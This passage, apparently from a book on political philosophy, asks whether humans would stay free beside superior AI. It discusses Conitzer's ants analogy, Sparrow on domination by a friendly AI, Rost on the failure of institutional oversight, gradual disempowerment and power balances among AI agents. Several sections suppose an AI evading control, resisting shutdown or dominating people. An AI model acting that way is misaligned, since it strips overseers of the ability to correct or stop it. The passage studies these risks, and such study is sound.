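An agent that cared about people might treat them well even if it had nothing to gain. In AI research, "alignment" is the attempt to make a system's goals match what people want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assumes that alignment succeeds and asks whether the result would be good for the weaker side. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans devote themselves to the ants' wishes, as the ants understand those wishes.

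In the first of his stories, people build bridges for the ants and rush to spear any anteater that comes near. They never learn about infectious disease, because no ant could want them to, so they can do nothing as the colonies die. In the next, people have more freedom and take satisfaction in killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to kill them. The ants cannot understand what is happening, let alone forbid it. A rule that people may act only in ways that ants can recognise might prevent this. But under that rule, people who had identified a deadly fungus could turn infected ants away from the colony, though not use a fungicide.

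People have more discretion in the later stories. In one, they may do anything except alter the anthills, so they colonise other planets to protect the ants that must stay on Earth. In another, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics. It decides to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is always a fact about what ants would want in such cases, because ants that could understand the question would be very different from real ants.

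His stories show a weakness in relying on Hume's laws of humanity. If the ants limit people to what ants can understand, they lose most of the help that people could give. If the ants set no such limit, people's judgement gradually replaces theirs. People, as the stronger side, then decide the terms on which the two species live, even though they have threatened nobody and want only to help.

The best objection to the comparison with ants is that people can ask questions, learn from explanations and refuse an offer. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing how the anaesthetic works, and people can understand a rule against moving them out of their homes without their consent. Conitzer considers that an AI might be more intelligent than people at everything and that people could still contribute usefully to its decisions. He is not confident of this, and suggests that quantum physics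 may already be near the limit of what people can understand. His worry is much stronger for opportunities that nobody has yet imagined than for protections that people already know they want, which include most of what justice has traditionally covered.

People would also have to build concern for others into an artificial agent before it became stronger than they are. If the farmers in the valley made a mistake in raising the child who later found the armour, they could correct it only while he was still small.

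### A kind master

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that pets are not free, however kind their owners are. He bases this on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if he never does. An agent that could do anything it liked with people would therefore dominate them even if it always acted in their interests.

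On this view, Ridge's space travellers do wrong even if they are right about what is good for the species they move, because they leave it no way to refuse.

Sparrow argues that it is not enough for an AI to ask people what they want before it acts. They must also be able to stop it when it ignores them. Citizens of a republic can contest what their government does and in the end overthrow it, but people could not do this to an AI that outwitted every attempt to control it. Even if designers guaranteed that an AI would never want to harm people, Sparrow thinks people would still be subject to its will if it could harm them whenever it wanted to. Making harm truly impossible would require permanent limits on what the AI could want. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superior intelligence, and warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.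 He concludes that if superintelligent AI is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

Sparrow's standard may be too demanding. Nineteen farmers could always gang up on the twentieth, and any citizen's neighbours could do the same to him, but people do not usually think this makes everyone unfree. Sparrow could answer that the neighbours would have to organise and defy the law, whereas a single agent would only have to decide. The difference is important, but it is one of degree. If freedom depends on how hard or unlikely interference is, an agent with extremely reliable good will might threaten people's freedom less than some human majorities do.

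The argument also implies that a well-meaning agent would owe people a means of stopping it, because kind treatment alone would leave them at its mercy. Similarly, the owner of Gyges' ring could reassure his neighbours only by handing over the ring.

Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines whether institutions could give people such control. Rost imagines a single AI system far more capable than any human institution. It has a limited job, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty, which it tries to do. People can suspend or replace it and must regularly renew its authority. Rost assesses this arrangement on six dimensions and finds structural failures on four, meaning failures that would occur however people designed the details.

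The arrangement fails on legitimacy because citizens could not understand the system's reasons well enough to judge them. It fails on non-domination because a system so much more capable than its overseers might evade any attempt to control it. It fails on subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should stay at the lowest level that can handle them, because parliaments would have a reason to hand one task after another to a system that did everything better. It fails on resilience because so much would depend on one system that its failure could be catastrophic. Rost thinks better institutions might solve the last two problems, but that legitimacy and non-domination require new political theory. Progress on the remaining dimensions, accountability and whether people can correct the system or shut it down, depends largely on engineering.

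Legislators may not follow all of a central bank's reasoning, but they can question its officials, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else to run it. One of these checks can work when another fails, but Rost finds that they would all weaken together if the bank became too clever for anyone to judge, because they all require overseers who can judge its performance for themselves. Rost also recalls Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC and who resigned after sixteen days, once the crisis was over. He had only a limited advantage over his fellow citizens and had to live among them afterwards.

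An obvious objection is that Rost takes the six standards from democratic and republican thought, so an agent that surpasses everyone is bound to fail them. Rost answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that they can distinguish between human institutions, but a defender of rule by superior minds would still ask why those minds should have to meet them. Two of the verdicts are also in some tension, because Rost treats shutdown as a problem that engineers might solve but non-domination as one that they cannot. People with a switch that the system could not disable would have much of the control that non-domination requires, although they might not know when to use the switch.

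### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also stop being roughly equal in power before any AI escaped human control. Hibbard thought the greatest danger was superior intelligence combined with corruptible human nature. If people can buy intelligence and use it to become richer, a small initial advantage will keep growing. He expected politicians to favour designs that kept AI from taking control of everyone, but also to favour teaming AI with people who were already rich and powerful.

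Hobbes's king and Hume's sultan needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. A ruler whose guards, tax collectors and informers were machines would not have this problem. He would be physically no stronger than anyone else and would still sleep, but the machines would keep everyone away from him while he slept.

Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without a coup or a rebellious AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and the changes can reinforce one another. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence governments, which may then do less to protect people from those companies.

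Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from people's work, so a general strike threatens four-fifths of its income. After automation it collects 400 units, only 20 of them from people's work, so a strike threatens a twentieth. The citizens may be richer and have the same constitution, but the government has less to lose by ignoring them.

The best reply is that people can have rights without being useful. Democratic governments pay pensioners, who do no paid work, and citizens could also own the companies that own the machines. But pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to grow old, and shareholders are protected only if officials enforce their rights. Hart thought a legal system needs willing support from only some of the people under it, and if machines do the enforcing, that number may become very small.

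### A balance among many agents

If there were many artificial agents of similar strength, rather than one, they would have reason to show one another some forbearance, like Hart's rival giants, and might agree on rules about computing power, territory or copying. Rost suggests that several systems with different objectives could check one another and so reduce the dangers of relying on a single system.

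Rules among the agents need not protect people. Hart's slave owners treated one another lawfully, and this made them better able to control their slaves. Rivalry between strong parties does not necessarily help the weak either, as the Melians found when Sparta did not save them from Athens. Agents competing for energy or land might harm people without being hostile to them.

People would do better if the agents needed their support. Suppose two agents each have a strength of 45 and all the people together have 10. Whichever agent wins the people's support has 55 against 45, so each has a reason to offer people good terms. But the two agents could instead agree to divide what people have, leaving people with 10 against 90. If a third agent with a strength of 10 appeared, the two rivals could seek its support instead, and the people's help would be worth less.

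A balance of power among the agents would also help people if some of the agents cared about them, since those agents could act as the onlooker did in the earlier repeated game. If three agents out of ten cared about people, the other seven might respect human property to keep the three as partners, even if they cared nothing for people themselves. Like Sugden's rule for members who can never contribute, this arrangement would work because the powerful enforced it against one another. The three would have to value people enough to risk a quarrel with the seven. If none of the agents cared about people, the balance would protect only the agents.

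Concern for people may also put an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose two agents start out equally strong, but one spends part of its income on protecting people while the other spends nothing. If the first grows by 4 per cent a year and the second by 5 per cent, the second will be about 2.6 times as strong after a century. The agents that cared about people would then need a way to limit the others' growth while they themselves were still strong enough to enforce the limit.
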